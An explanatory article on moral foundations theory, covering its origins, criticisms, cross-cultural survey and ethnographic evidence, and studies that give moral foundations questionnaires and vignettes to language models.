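# Moral Foundations Theory: Universal Moral Intuitions and Their Use in Judging AI Values

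## What moral foundations theory claims, and the objections to its premises

Moral foundations theory is a social psychology account of where moral judgments come from and why they differ between societies. Jonathan Haidt, Craig Joseph, Jesse Graham and colleagues have developed it since 2004. They hold that people everywhere inherit the same few kinds of moral intuition, and that cultures and political camps weight them differently. They use "moral foundation" to mean an inborn readiness to react morally to one kind of situation, such as a child in pain or a partner who cheats. The original five are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Haidt added liberty in 2012.

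The theory comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because people disagree about which values developers should train language models to act on. If all humans share a short list of moral concerns, that list is an obvious candidate for values that a model could serve in any country. Psychologists have also written questionnaires to measure the foundations, and researchers can give these to a model as easily as to a person. Both uses depend on how well the theory describes people.

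### Origins

According to *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013), the theory grew out of dissatisfaction with the work of Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern psychology of moral development. Kohlberg thought that all morality came down to justice, and that children in every culture come to understand justice by practicing seeing things from other people's positions. He considered respect for authority and loyalty to a group a stage to outgrow.

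The anthropologist Richard Shweder thought Kohlberg's tradition covered only the concerns that secular Western societies develop most. Based on his research in Bhubaneswar, India, he proposed that people around the world talk about morality in one or more of three languages. The ethic of autonomy concerns harm, rights and justice; the ethic of community concerns duty, respect and loyalty; and the ethic of divinity concerns purity, sanctity and sin. Shweder found, for example, that Brahmins thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death.

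In 1993 Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias published a study of whether people condemn acts that hurt nobody. They told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States stories about offensive but harmless acts. In one, a car kills a family's dog, and the family cooks and eats it. Students at elite universities mostly treated such acts as matters of convention or personal taste. Most of the other groups, especially poorer people, called them morally wrong.

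Haidt and Joseph (2004) first stated the theory in *Intuitive ethics*. They took five works, two on what is universal in human life, two on what varies between cultures, and one on the social behavior of other primates. They listed the situations that people or chimpanzees clearly evaluate as good or bad, and counted how many of the works mentioned each. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity as a fourth foundation, based on their own and others' research. Group loyalty appears only in an endnote, as the best candidate for a fifth, although later accounts by the theory's founders credit the 2004 article with all five foundations.

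Haidt's book "The Righteous Mind" (2012) brought the theory to a general audience. It calls purity "sanctity" and compares the foundations to taste receptors, a comparison the 2004 article had already made. People everywhere have the same few taste receptors. Cuisines differ enormously because each has its own history, but they all have to appeal to those receptors. Haidt thinks moralities are likewise cultural products that have to appeal to a shared set of moral receptors.

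Moral foundations theory describes what people moralize, which is separate from Haidt's opinion of what they ought to moralize. The psychologist John Jost objected in 2009 that calling loyalty, authority and purity "moral" could legitimize jingoism, blind obedience and prejudice. Graham and colleagues accepted that some of their earlier writing had not clearly separated description from prescription.

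### How a foundation is supposed to work

The adaptive problem behind the care foundation is that human children depend on adults for years. Mothers who quickly noticed signs of distress raised more surviving children than mothers who did not, so natural selection favored minds that were ready to notice. Haidt and Joseph call such a readiness a module, a small piece of mental programming that takes one kind of input and gives a fast, automatic response. The module's original trigger, the input it evolved to detect, is distress in one's own child. The response is a flash of approval or disapproval, which in strong cases becomes a full emotion such as compassion for the victim or anger at whoever caused the harm. Reasoning mostly comes afterwards, when people have to explain or defend what they already feel.

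Culture then changes what triggers each moral intuition. The triggers of care now include other people's children, baby seals and starving adults on television. Cultures can also narrow the set of triggers, as Nazi Germany did when it recast compassion as the vice of softness. Adults can also use one intuition to counter another. Haidt and Joseph suggest that people who teach children racism probably do it by provoking disgust at a group's supposed dirtiness, or anger at its supposed cheating.

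Graham and colleagues define "innate" as "organized in advance of experience." They borrow the psychologist Gary Marcus's image of nature writing a first draft of the mind, which experience then revises. They illustrate this with an experiment by Susan Mineka and Michael Cook on young rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes. After watching a single video of an adult monkey reacting in fear to a plastic snake, the young monkeys feared the snake too. A similar video with plastic flowers did not make them fear flowers. The monkeys could therefore learn one fear far more easily than the other. On this view, moral development works the same way. A girl in a traditional Hindu household who bows to elders and gods throughout childhood grows up with an automatic sense of deference. A girl in a secular American household starts with the same readiness to learn deference but may never develop it.

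The table condenses the original five foundations as Graham and colleagues describe them.

| Foundation | Adaptive problem | Original trigger | Example of a trigger today | Typical feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | Distress in one's own child | A baby seal | Compassion, anger at the perpetrator |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating or cooperation | A vending machine that keeps the money | Anger, gratitude, guilt |
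| Loyalty | Forming coalitions that hold together | A threat to the group | A national sports team | Group pride, rage at traitors |
| Authority | Getting on within a hierarchy | Signs of high or low rank | A boss | Respect, fear |
| Purity | Avoiding infectious disease | Waste, diseased people | Sexual behavior that people see as deviant | Disgust |

Researchers often call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity the binding foundations, because they hold groups together.

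### What counts as a foundation, and what "universal" means

For nine years the list had no explicit entry test. Graham and colleagues supplied one in 2013, modeled on the psychologist Paul Ekman's criteria for basic emotions:

1. People commonly judge third parties by it. A concern that never comes up in gossip is a poor candidate.
2. Violations set off quick, automatic reactions with feeling in them, even in response to a picture or a one-sentence story.
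3. The concern is culturally widespread.
4. There is evidence of innate preparedness, for instance in other primates or in children too young for anyone to have taught them.
5. An evolutionary model shows what advantage it gave.

A newcomer must also be distinct from the foundations already on the list.

The theory requires less cultural spread than its reputation suggests. Graham and colleagues expect a foundation to appear in some form in most human cultures, and they accept that some cultures actively suppress one. Ten years later, Atari, Haidt and colleagues restated the requirement in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* as "cultural ubiquity though not necessarily universality". So "universal" describes the innate first draft of the moral mind, which nobody can observe directly, rather than the values that adults hold. Hunter-gatherer societies, for example, are generally egalitarian. Graham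 and colleagues count this as suppression of the authority foundation, because hierarchies emerge very quickly once such groups take up farming.

That reading may be right, but if an absent foundation can always count as a suppressed one, a society without it is weak evidence against the theory, and the case for the foundation has to rest mostly on the other criteria. A foundation could also be universal in the theory's sense while many people reject the values that others build on it. Anyone who hopes to find agreed values for AI in the list therefore needs a stronger kind of universality than the theory offers.

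Some foundations meet the criterion of innate preparedness better than others. In 2013 Graham and colleagues cited studies of both infants and other primates for care, fairness and loyalty, though they called the primate evidence on fairness anecdotal and disputed. For authority they cited studies of primates but not of infants. For purity they cited neither, and they presumed that it evolved last, perhaps alongside religion.

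### Additions to the list

The founders never presented the five foundations as complete. In 2007 they offered $1,000 to anyone who could demonstrate a new foundation or show that an existing one should go. Nobody won the full prize, but three entries earned $500 each, including Jost's, which pointed out that the list had no place for liberty and oppression. Studies of American libertarians also suggested this gap. In a comment that the economist Bryan Caplan reproduced in Bet On It's *Haidt Responds*, Haidt wrote that he and his colleagues had designed the theory to explain differences between cultures. When they applied it to politics, they saw that they were missing something about liberty, and that fairness was more complicated than they had assumed.

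The founders reversed their position on whether equality is a separate foundation. In 2013 Graham and colleagues argued that it was not, because equal shares are simply what people deserve when all have contributed equally. By 2023 Atari and colleagues, including Haidt and Graham, had split fairness into equality (equal treatment and equal shares) and proportionality (reward in line with contribution). Other psychologists had shown that the two beliefs are distinct in practice, and that someone can favor pay by merit while also wanting less inequality in society. The 2012 and 2023 lists both have six foundations, but the later one includes two kinds of fairness and omits liberty.

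Honesty is another candidate foundation, because when researchers asked people what they felt guilty about, people mentioned violations of honesty most often. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner proposed ownership, which matters even among the !Kung, a foraging people of southern Africa. Honor is also a candidate. In Iran, Atari, Graham and Morteza Dehghani found a value called *qeirat*, the protection of female relatives, partners, family and nation, which has no close equivalent among the original five foundations.

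### The instruments

Most evidence about the foundations comes from three instruments. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which Graham and colleagues published in 2011, has 30 items in two parts. In one part, people rate how relevant various considerations are to their judgments of right and wrong, such as the fairness item "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others". In the other, they agree or disagree with moral statements.

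The 2023 revision, the MFQ-2, has 36 items and measures care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Atari and colleagues developed it with data from 25 populations, partly because scores on the older questionnaire did not compare well across countries. For one equality item, people rate how well their own opinion matches the statement that the world would be better if everyone earned the same amount of money.

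In the Moral Foundations Vignettes, people read short descriptions of concrete acts, each meant to violate one foundation, and rate how wrong they are. *Scents of right and wrong* (2026), a study of smell and moral judgment, used items in this style, such as "You see a person stepping on a kitten's tail" for care. People report their principles in the questionnaires, but with vignettes they only judge an act, which is closer to the fast reactions that the theory is about.

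### Is any of it innate?

Christopher Suhler and the philosopher Patricia Churchland published the best-known criticism of the theory's biological claims in 2011. They argued that Haidt used "innate" and "module" in confusing ways, and that separate moral modules do not fit what neuroscientists have learned about how the brain develops and organizes itself. They said a theory of inborn morality amounts to hand waving without support from genetics, neurobiology and developmental psychology. They also called the list of foundations contrived, because other candidates, such as industry and modesty, seemed equally good to them.

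Haidt and Joseph replied in the same journal that year with a fuller account of moral modules, and Graham and colleagues continued the reply in 2013. They reject the demand to identify genes and circuits. At the time, they noted, nobody could find a set of genes that explained even 5% of the variation in human height, so nobody should expect to find the genes for loyalty. That comparison is now out of date, since by 2022 geneticists could account for about 40% of the variation in people of European ancestry. But the argument still holds, because psychologists can have good evidence that a trait is partly inborn long before anyone finds its genes.

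Graham and colleagues accept developmental psychology as a fair test of innateness, but the evidence they drew from it has weakened. They relied on experiments in which infants preferred puppets that helped others to puppets that hindered them. The ManyBabies consortium repeated the basic experiment in dozens of laboratories and reported in 2024 that infants showed no such preference. One failed replication does not refute all the infant research, but the original finding was among those most often cited as evidence of an inborn sense of care.

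Graham and colleagues also say that a reader can accept the theory without accepting modules, as long as they believe that evolution gave the moral mind some organization before experience. This makes the position easier to defend but much less specific. Few psychologists would deny that people learn some moral concerns more easily than others, but it is still an open question whether those concerns are the five the theory names.

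The founders concede much of the charge that the list is contrived. They compare counting foundations to counting planets, where astronomers have to decide which orbiting bodies are important enough to include, and they expected from the start that their list would change. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* (2026) fairly summarizes the evidence as mixed for exactly five or six foundations, but better for the claim that people distinguish between kinds of moral norm, such as harm, fairness and loyalty.

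### Is it all harm?

The psychologist Kurt Gray and his colleagues object to the theory's pluralism because they think people have a single moral template, which concerns harm. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) describe this template as an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable patient, and write it A→P. As they explained in *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, people compare an act that breaks a norm with this template, and the closer the match, the more robust the moral judgment.

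Harm here means whatever the person judging perceives as harm. Someone who believes that blasphemy endangers a community's souls perceives a victim where an atheist sees none. Schein and Gray therefore accept that people hold many different values, including purity. But they deny that each value has its own mental mechanism, or that anyone condemns an act they intuitively see as harmless.

Graham and colleagues reply that this stretches "harm" until it covers anything a person thinks is bad, at which point the claim explains very little. Graham and Haidt made the case for pluralism again in a 2018 chapter with several colleagues. The 2013 version lists three findings that a single harm template should not produce:

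- People judge acts more harshly when something unrelated, such as a bad smell, disgusts them.
- Whether an act was intentional matters a great deal when people judge an assault, and much less when they judge incest.
- People draw harsh conclusions about someone's character from acts that hurt nobody.

The finding about disgust has not held up. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which unrelated disgust did not increase moral condemnation, along with a drug study suggesting that disgust does not cause condemnation. The result on intention has held up better, but Gray and Jonathan Keeney have pointed out that the purity stories researchers use tend to be stranger and less severe than the harm stories, so a difference between them may come from the strangeness.

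Researchers who argue that moral judgment is based on harm have continued to publish support for their view. In *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, Gray and Pratt (2025) review philosophy, anthropology and psychology and conclude that people everywhere construct harm from intention, causation and suffering, while culture determines where they see it. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026), Womick, Kubin and colleagues, including Gray, report twelve studies of people's assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to mistreatment. These assumptions usually explained the link between political ideology and moral judgment better than the moral foundations did.

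That result counts against the theory as an explanation of politics. It is weaker evidence about the mental processes behind moral judgment, since one measure can predict better than another without capturing the only cause. The studies also sort potential victims into four groups: the environment, the othered, the powerful and the divine. If God can be a victim, much of what Haidt calls purity becomes harm by definition, and Graham's objection to stretching the concept of harm applies again.

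Knowing whether people perceive harm or condemn the act first would settle the matter. Gray's account requires them to perceive harm first and condemn the act because of it. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* defends that order, but it also cites researchers who find that people condemn first and see harm as a result.

### Both objections and the family dog

The family that eats its dead dog is a useful test because Haidt and Joseph rely on the case themselves. They report that American college students admit to a flash of disgust at the story and then try, "often comically", to justify it. They attribute this to corpses being among the original triggers of purity, so the students still feel disgust even though their culture no longer supplies a purity morality that would justify it.

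The students' confusion is decent evidence that the feeling comes before the reasons, but it is almost no evidence about whether the feeling is inborn. A child who grows up with a dog learns early that dogs are companions and not food, and ordinary learning could produce the same immediate feeling. To answer Suhler and Churchland, someone would need a human counterpart of the monkey experiment, showing that children learn a taboo on eating pets or corpses faster than an arbitrary taboo that adults teach with equal effort.

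The 1993 study seems to offer stronger evidence against Gray, but it is inconclusive. Whether the acts would bother people to witness predicted their moral judgments better than whether they thought anyone came to harm. These data are correlations, so they cannot show whether the moral judgments came before or after the other responses. Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward also reported in 2014 that people automatically perceive victims in acts that experimenters had designed to be harmless. Someone who condemns the dinner may be perceiving harm to the dog, the children at the table or the family's health without mentioning it to an interviewer.

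The story is also awkward for pluralists. Disgust at the meat would fall under purity, pity for the animal under care, and anger at the treatment of a companion under loyalty. A rating of how wrong the dinner was doesn't show which of these reactions produced it.

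## What surveys of people show about universality

The best-known survey finding about the foundations concerns politics in the United States. In *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek reported four studies, using different methods, in which liberals endorsed care and fairness more than loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives weighted all five more equally.

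Researchers have replicated the link between foundation scores and political orientation many times, though it does not hold for everyone. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) cites a meta-analysis in which the two had almost no correlation among Black participants. In Atari and colleagues' study of 19 populations outside the United States, people on the left scored higher on care and equality, and people on the right scored higher on the other four foundations. But the study fitted a single average pattern to all 19 populations, so it does not show which countries follow that pattern.

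Moral foundations theory treats the foundations as a cause of political views. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, tested the direction of influence with three data sets from two countries, in which the same people answered the same questions more than once. Political attitudes were steadier over time than foundation scores. They also found what they call "some evidence" that attitudes predicted foundation scores better than the reverse. Penn State's news report, *Political affiliation may help drive and shape a person's morals*, states the result more strongly, describing ideology as two or three times better at predicting foundations and morals as not predicting ideology at all. Hatemi adds there that prediction does not prove causation.

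An unreliable questionnaire could produce the same result, because random error makes scores look unstable and weakens their predictions. Hatemi and colleagues checked for this and found no sign that it explained their earlier, similar findings. They still limit their conclusion to the foundations as the MFQ measures them. That limit matters because people can adjust the principles they report to match their party without changing their gut reactions. Zakharin and Bates describe an experiment by David Ciuk that fits this reading. When he wrote partisan cues into the questionnaire's items, people's answers shifted with their party.

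Everyone could share the foundations even if party loyalty shifts people's answers, so these findings don't rule out universality. But two groups with different scores may differ in their politics rather than in their underlying moral intuitions.

### What it takes to compare two countries

Nobody can observe a person's concern for purity directly. Psychologists infer it from answers to several items, using a simple model of each answer:

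answer = intercept + loading × concern + error

The loading is how much the answer rises as the concern gets stronger. The intercept is the answer to expect from someone whose concern sits at the zero point of the scale. A questionnaire has measurement invariance when the model works the same way in every group, and researchers test this in steps, each stricter than the one before:

1. **Same structure.** The same items belong together in every country, and form the same foundations.
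2. **Same loadings.** A given increase in concern raises the answer by the same amount everywhere. Researchers can then compare how a foundation relates to other things, such as religiosity.
3. **Same intercepts.** People with equal concern give the same answer wherever they live. Only then can researchers compare average scores.

One purity item in the MFQ-2 is about whether the human body "should be treated like a temple, housing something sacred within". Suppose people in one country know the phrase from sermons, and so agree with it half a point more than people elsewhere who care equally about purity. That country's average on the item will be half a point too high. In *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science*, Maassen, D'Urso and colleagues say that group averages can be compared meaningfully only if there is measurement invariance, which this item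 would lack. As their title suggests, they think psychologists neglect to test for it.

The original MFQ was poorly suited to pass such tests. Graham and colleagues validated it in 2011 with more than 34,000 people who visited a research website, YourMorals.org, and answered in English. Of these, 94.7% came from Western industrialized democracies, and the other 5.3% came from Eastern Europe, Latin America, Africa and Asia. The researchers still compared Eastern with Western participants, and found somewhat stronger concern for loyalty and purity in the East. But English speakers who visit an American website to explore their own morals are not a representative sample of people in Asia, and nobody had yet shown that scores were comparable between the two groups.

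### The original questionnaire abroad

In 2020, Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier published a test of the older questionnaire across 27 countries. About 8,000 people at universities and colleges completed a 20-item version in an official language of their country. Iurino and Saucier divided the countries into three sets of nine, each spread across the world's regions, so they could build a model on one set and check it on the next.

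The five-foundation model failed in all nine countries of the first set. In each country, the estimated correlation between at least two foundations was above 1. Such a correlation is impossible, and it usually means that a model contains more factors than the data can separate. The nine countries included the United States and Germany, so the model did not fail only in places far from where psychologists wrote the survey items.

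Iurino and Saucier then pooled the nine countries and rotated the results as close as they could to the intended structure. By their count, only 10 of the 20 items loaded highest on the foundation they were meant to measure. The item on compassion for the suffering loaded highest on fairness rather than care, and the item on pride in one's country's history loaded highest on authority rather than loyalty. A model revised to match these results ran in six of the nine countries in the second set, but in only two of the nine in the third.

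The model failed the invariance tests even in the six countries where it ran. Researchers often judge such models by the comparative fit index, which has a maximum of 1 and should conventionally exceed .95. The index was .87 when Iurino and Saucier required only the same structure across countries, and .62 when they also required the same loadings and intercepts. They admit that a longer questionnaire, larger samples or a random order of items might have helped. However, two other psychological questionnaires did better on data from the same survey, so the respondents were probably not the main problem.

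Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable...* (2019). They used data from 30 societies, some WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and some not. Their model had a fit index of .94 in both groups, just under the conventional standard.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the questionnaires. According to Zakharin and Bates, the 30-society data contained only the 15 relevance items of the MFQ, though Atari and colleagues describe the same data as the 20-item version. Iurino and Saucier's version mixed relevance ratings with agreement ratings. People tend to answer questions in the same format similarly, whatever the content, which can make the foundations harder to tell apart. In the pooled data from Iurino and Saucier's first nine countries, only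 one of the five factors drew substantially on items in both formats.

The teams also grouped people differently. Doğruyol and colleagues compared a Western bloc of 4,971 people with a non-Western bloc of 1,997, whereas Iurino and Saucier fitted their models country by country. Two blocs can resemble each other even if the countries within them differ greatly. In the title of Doğruyol and colleagues' paper, "stable" means that the structure was the same in both blocs, which is the first step of invariance. The loadings differed, so the second step failed. The two studies reached different conclusions about whether the MFQ measures five foundations around the world, but neither supports comparing national averages on it.

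Five foundations may not be the right number in the West either. Zakharin and Bates collected published results for the MFQ from many countries and found no five-factor model that fitted well. Their own model has seven foundations, separating purity from sanctity and loyalty to one's clan from loyalty to one's country. They also added factors for the question format, for a general tendency to agree, and for a left or right "tilt". Extra factors almost always improve a model's fit, but this model also fitted well in four further samples, including data from Australia and China.

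### The revised questionnaire in 19 populations

Atari and colleagues designed the MFQ-2 to fix these problems. They dropped the relevance format and cut a pool of 116 new items to 50 with the help of participants in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. Their main study, in May 2021, tested the 50 items in 19 other populations, including Nigeria, Japan, Russia, Peru and Saudi Arabia. A survey company recruited about 200 people in each, 3,902 in all, and aimed to match each country's mix of ages, genders and political views. The researchers kept the 36 items that worked best.

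The new questionnaire did much better. The same six-foundation structure appeared in all 19 populations, although the fit index in the strict version of the test was .896, below the .95 that critics had demanded of the old questionnaire. The loadings were almost identical across populations. For the intercepts, Atari and colleagues used a method that allows up to 25% of a foundation's intercepts to deviate.

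They then examined how scores changed with cultural distance from the United States, their stand-in for WEIRD societies. The distance index runs from 0, for identical populations, to 1. Of the 14 populations with a value on the index, New Zealand was closest at .053 and Egypt was furthest at .234.

| Foundation | Correlation with cultural distance from the US | Intercepts that deviated (limit 25%) |
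|---|---|---|
| Care | .16 | 5.3% |
| Equality | .16 (not reliable) | 21.9% |
| Proportionality | .18 | 11.4% |
| Loyalty | .25 | 24.6% |
| Authority | .15 | 16.7% |
| Purity | .43 | 39.5% |

People further from the United States scored higher on every foundation, and the difference was statistically reliable for all but equality. Purity had a much larger correlation than any other foundation, and loyalty had the second largest. But purity failed the invariance test by a wide margin and loyalty only just passed, so scores are hardest to compare for the foundations that seem to vary most between cultures.

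Atari and colleagues advise caution about average purity scores. They trace the problem mostly to Argentina and Chile, but by their own figures those two countries account for only 8.8 of the 39.5 percentage points. The temple item was the most problematic.

The difference in purity scores between countries is still probably real, though its size is uncertain. Egyptians averaged 4.19 on the five-point scale and the Irish 2.51, and only very large differences in intercepts could account for the whole gap. The difference also fits what anthropologists such as Shweder had found by other methods. Religion seems to explain much of it. Whether a person was Muslim, Christian or unaffiliated accounted for 46% of the variation in purity scores, compared with less than 10% for care, equality or proportionality.

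There is more reason to doubt the smaller correlations. Agreeing with any of the 36 items raises a score, so a population that tends to agree with survey statements will score higher on every foundation, which is the pattern in the table. Muslims also scored highest of the three religious groups on all six foundations. The correlations exclude the five populations with no value on the distance index, including Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

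### How the foundations hang together

A person's concern for one foundation partly predicts their concern for the others. Atari and colleagues mapped these links as a network for each of 19 populations, and called a foundation central if its links to the others had a high total strength. Authority was the most central in 14 populations, loyalty in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Argentina, equality in Belgium, and proportionality in Morocco. Where authority is the most central, a person's concern for authority predicts their other moral concerns better than any other single score does. This could be true even in a country where few people care much about authority.

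The networks also cast doubt on the division into individualizing and binding foundations. In American data, care and fairness clearly form one cluster, and loyalty, authority and purity form another. In 16 of the 19 populations, all six foundations formed a single cluster. The article reports that "four" samples had two clusters but names only three (Ireland, New Zealand and Peru), which is the number needed to reach 19. In Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality split off from the rest, much as in the United States. In Peru, equality clustered with purity, a grouping that isn't in the theory.

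Each country's sample had only about 200 people, so a weak individualizing-binding split could have gone undetected. But the split did appear in the Irish and New Zealand samples, which were no larger. The safest reading is that the split describes some English-speaking countries well and that researchers should not assume it elsewhere.

The relationship between equality and proportionality, two ideas of fairness, also varies by country. In Belgium, how much people valued one was unrelated to how much they valued the other. In the United Arab Emirates, the two had a correlation of .47, so people who cared about one tended to care about the other. The American argument between equal shares and rewards for merit may therefore not divide people everywhere.

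Everyone in these samples was educated enough to complete a long survey online, and nobody came from a small-scale society that lives by hunting, herding or subsistence farming. Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans answered in English, and the article lists Spanish as the survey language in Morocco. People who join online panels and answer in a second language probably resemble Westerners more than their neighbors do, so the study may well understate how much morality varies across societies.

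Other researchers are now validating the MFQ-2 country by country, and have done so in Poland and Italy. In *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) published a plan to test a German version on about 1,200 people. They expect that purity and loyalty may work less well in a secular country. They will also test whether loyalty splits into loyalty to a group and loyalty to a country, so the list of foundations could change again. Recent findings suggest this split, and Zakharin and Bates found it with the older questionnaire.

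Even with a better questionnaire, people can only respond to the items it includes. For *Foundations of morality in Iran*, researchers also interviewed Iranians about their values and found a possible further foundation, *qeirat*, that MFQ scores would not have revealed.

### Sixty societies without a questionnaire

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, went to what anthropologists had already written. They wanted to test a rival theory, morality as cooperation, which holds that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of living and working together. They took the problems from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Two people who want the same piece of land, for instance, can fight over it or divide it, and dividing it leaves both better off than a costly fight. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of the cooperative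 solution. It names seven such behaviors:

- helping kin
- helping one's group
- returning favors and injuries
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting other people's property

Curry and colleagues' list includes rough counterparts of loyalty, authority and fairness. They left out care because they think it combines kinds of helping that evolved for different reasons, and purity because they see no link between it and cooperation.

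They searched archived ethnographies of 60 societies, which earlier scholars had chosen to represent the world's regions. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived in each for more than a year and knew the language. The search found 3,460 paragraphs about morals in books and articles published over three centuries. Coders then recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviors as good or bad.

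In 961 of the 962 observations, people considered the behavior good. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific island people, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. Seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as respecting property. The seven behaviors appeared about equally often in every region.

This evidence is valuable because it covers people whom online surveys miss. It also makes it hard to argue that moral rules vary without limit, since a society that despised courage or thought it wrong to help relatives would probably have appeared in 60 detailed records.

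The records are much weaker evidence that all seven values exist everywhere. Curry and colleagues found an average of only 4.4 of the seven per society. The missing values may be absent, or ethnographers may not have written about them. Fairness was the rarest value and the hardest to code. The third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, counted general sharing as fairness and at first barely agreed with the two authors who had already coded the paragraphs. That coder also saw only the 1,426 paragraphs the authors had picked out as relevant, and so could not catch a counterexample they had missed.

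The coding rules also contributed to the near-perfect score. Any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, although the words may have been the ethnographer's and not the community's. "Brave" and "loving" are terms of praise in English, so a paragraph that uses them can hardly count against the theory. Curry and colleagues can also explain exceptions, because they expect people to condemn cooperation when it interferes with some larger cooperation. Similarly, they explain the Chuuk thieves by saying that respect for boldness outweighed respect for property. Moral foundations theory has the same weakness when a missing foundation is counted as a suppressed one.

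Records of this kind also can't show how people rank the values when they conflict. In 18 other passages, two of the seven values conflicted, and half of these conflicts were between helping family and helping the group. Two societies can both praise loyalty to kin and to the community but disagree about whether a man should report his brother for theft.

Atari and colleagues object that the seven leave out purity, the foundation that varied most in their own surveys. Curry and colleagues never coded for purity, so their results don't show how widespread it is. Searching the same archive for rules about food, sex and the dead could help to answer that.

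## What tests of language models show

Researchers have been giving the foundation questionnaires to language models since at least 2022, and the results seem to contradict each other. In the best-known early study, most models answered more like conservatives than liberals. In later studies, models judged cruelty and cheating more harshly than the average American does, and disloyalty and disobedience less harshly.

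### GPT-3 and PaLM take the questionnaire

In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues gave the MFQ to four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and one of Google's PaLM. The paper appeared at the EMNLP conference in 2024, and the models tested are now several generations old.

They put each item to each model 50 times, starting afresh every time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The most common answer counted as the model's answer. They then compared each model with liberals, moderates and conservatives in three samples: anonymous visitors to a research website, American students and Korean students. Their measure of distance was simple:

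distance = sum over the five foundations of |model's score − group's average score|

Each foundation has a score from 0 to 5, so a distance of 1.230 means an average gap of about a quarter of a point per foundation.

| Model | Nearest group | Distance | Next nearest group | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Babbage | American conservatives | 2.600 | Anonymous conservatives | 3.230 |
| GPT-3 Curie | Korean conservatives | 3.500 | American moderates | 3.750 |
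| GPT-3 DaVinci2 | Anonymous conservatives | 1.230 | Anonymous moderates | 1.483 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci3 | Korean moderates | 1.817 | Korean liberals | 1.833 |
| PaLM | Korean conservatives | 0.900 | Korean moderates | 0.933 |

Four of the five models were closest to a conservative group, though PaLM was almost as close to Korean moderates. The resemblance may have little to do with politics, because conservatives weight the five foundations more evenly than liberals do. A model that gives similar ratings to everything will therefore score close to conservatives. DaVinci2 weighted the foundations fairly evenly, giving somewhat more weight to care and fairness.

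DaVinci3 was the exception. OpenAI is thought to have trained it on human feedback, meaning people's ratings of its answers, and Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that this training moved the model away from human opinion. Their figures are mixed, with DaVinci3 closer than DaVinci2 to five of the nine groups, further from three and equally far from one.

To test whether the scores depended on context, Abdulhai and colleagues put 50 random passages of dialogue from books before the questionnaire. DaVinci2's fairness and loyalty scores barely changed, while its care and authority scores varied more. PaLM's scores were more stable overall. A single sentence about politics had much larger effects than the random dialogue. The prompt "You are politically conservative" made DaVinci2's scores less like those of actual conservatives than they were with no instruction, because it lowered the score for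 fairness, which conservatives value highly. The researchers think the model may have learned a caricature of conservatism from its training text.

### The donation task

A questionnaire score matters more if it correlates with behavior. For each moral foundation, Abdulhai and colleagues therefore looked for the instruction that most raised DaVinci2's score relative to its scores on the other foundations. They then gave the model each instruction before a conversation in which someone asked it to donate to Save the Children. If it agreed, it could choose to give between $10 and $250.

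The model donated an average of $88 when given the care instruction, "You do not like to cause harm," and $145 when given the loyalty instruction, "You would sacrifice yourself for your country." When told "You are politically conservative," it donated an average of $24 because it usually refused to give anything.

These results show that one sentence can change what a model does on an unrelated task, but they are poor evidence that the foundations caused the change. The average donation with no instruction was $93, so the care instruction made almost no difference, and its spread was $35 either way. The spread for the conservative instruction was $51, more than twice the average donation. The loyalty instruction mentions self-sacrifice, which could raise donations regardless of the model's loyalty score. The instruction that most raised purity was "You believe that some people are more important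 than others," which has no obvious connection to purity.

The effects were also inconsistent in direction. Conservatives usually score higher on loyalty and authority, but the instructions for those two foundations raised donations, while the conservative instruction lowered them. Abdulhai and colleagues call this "somewhat contradictory."

### Later models and the vignettes

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) tested 21 models from six companies on 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Kirgis compared their ratings with those of American adults whom Scott Clifford and colleagues had surveyed when they created the vignettes.

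Models and people ranked the foundations in roughly the same order. On average, though, the models were harsher than people about violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient about authority, purity and especially loyalty, where the gap was largest. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average. Kirgis infers this trend from a two-dimensional map of the ratings and does not test it separately. The newest models he tested date from the first half of 2025, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

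Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (2026), found a similar pattern when they gave 90 vignettes to six models, including GPT-4, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek V-3. All six rated violations of care and fairness as worse than violations of the binding foundations, by 0.53 to 0.93 points on the same scale. But they had no human ratings for comparison, so part of the gap may arise because some vignettes describe milder wrongs than others.

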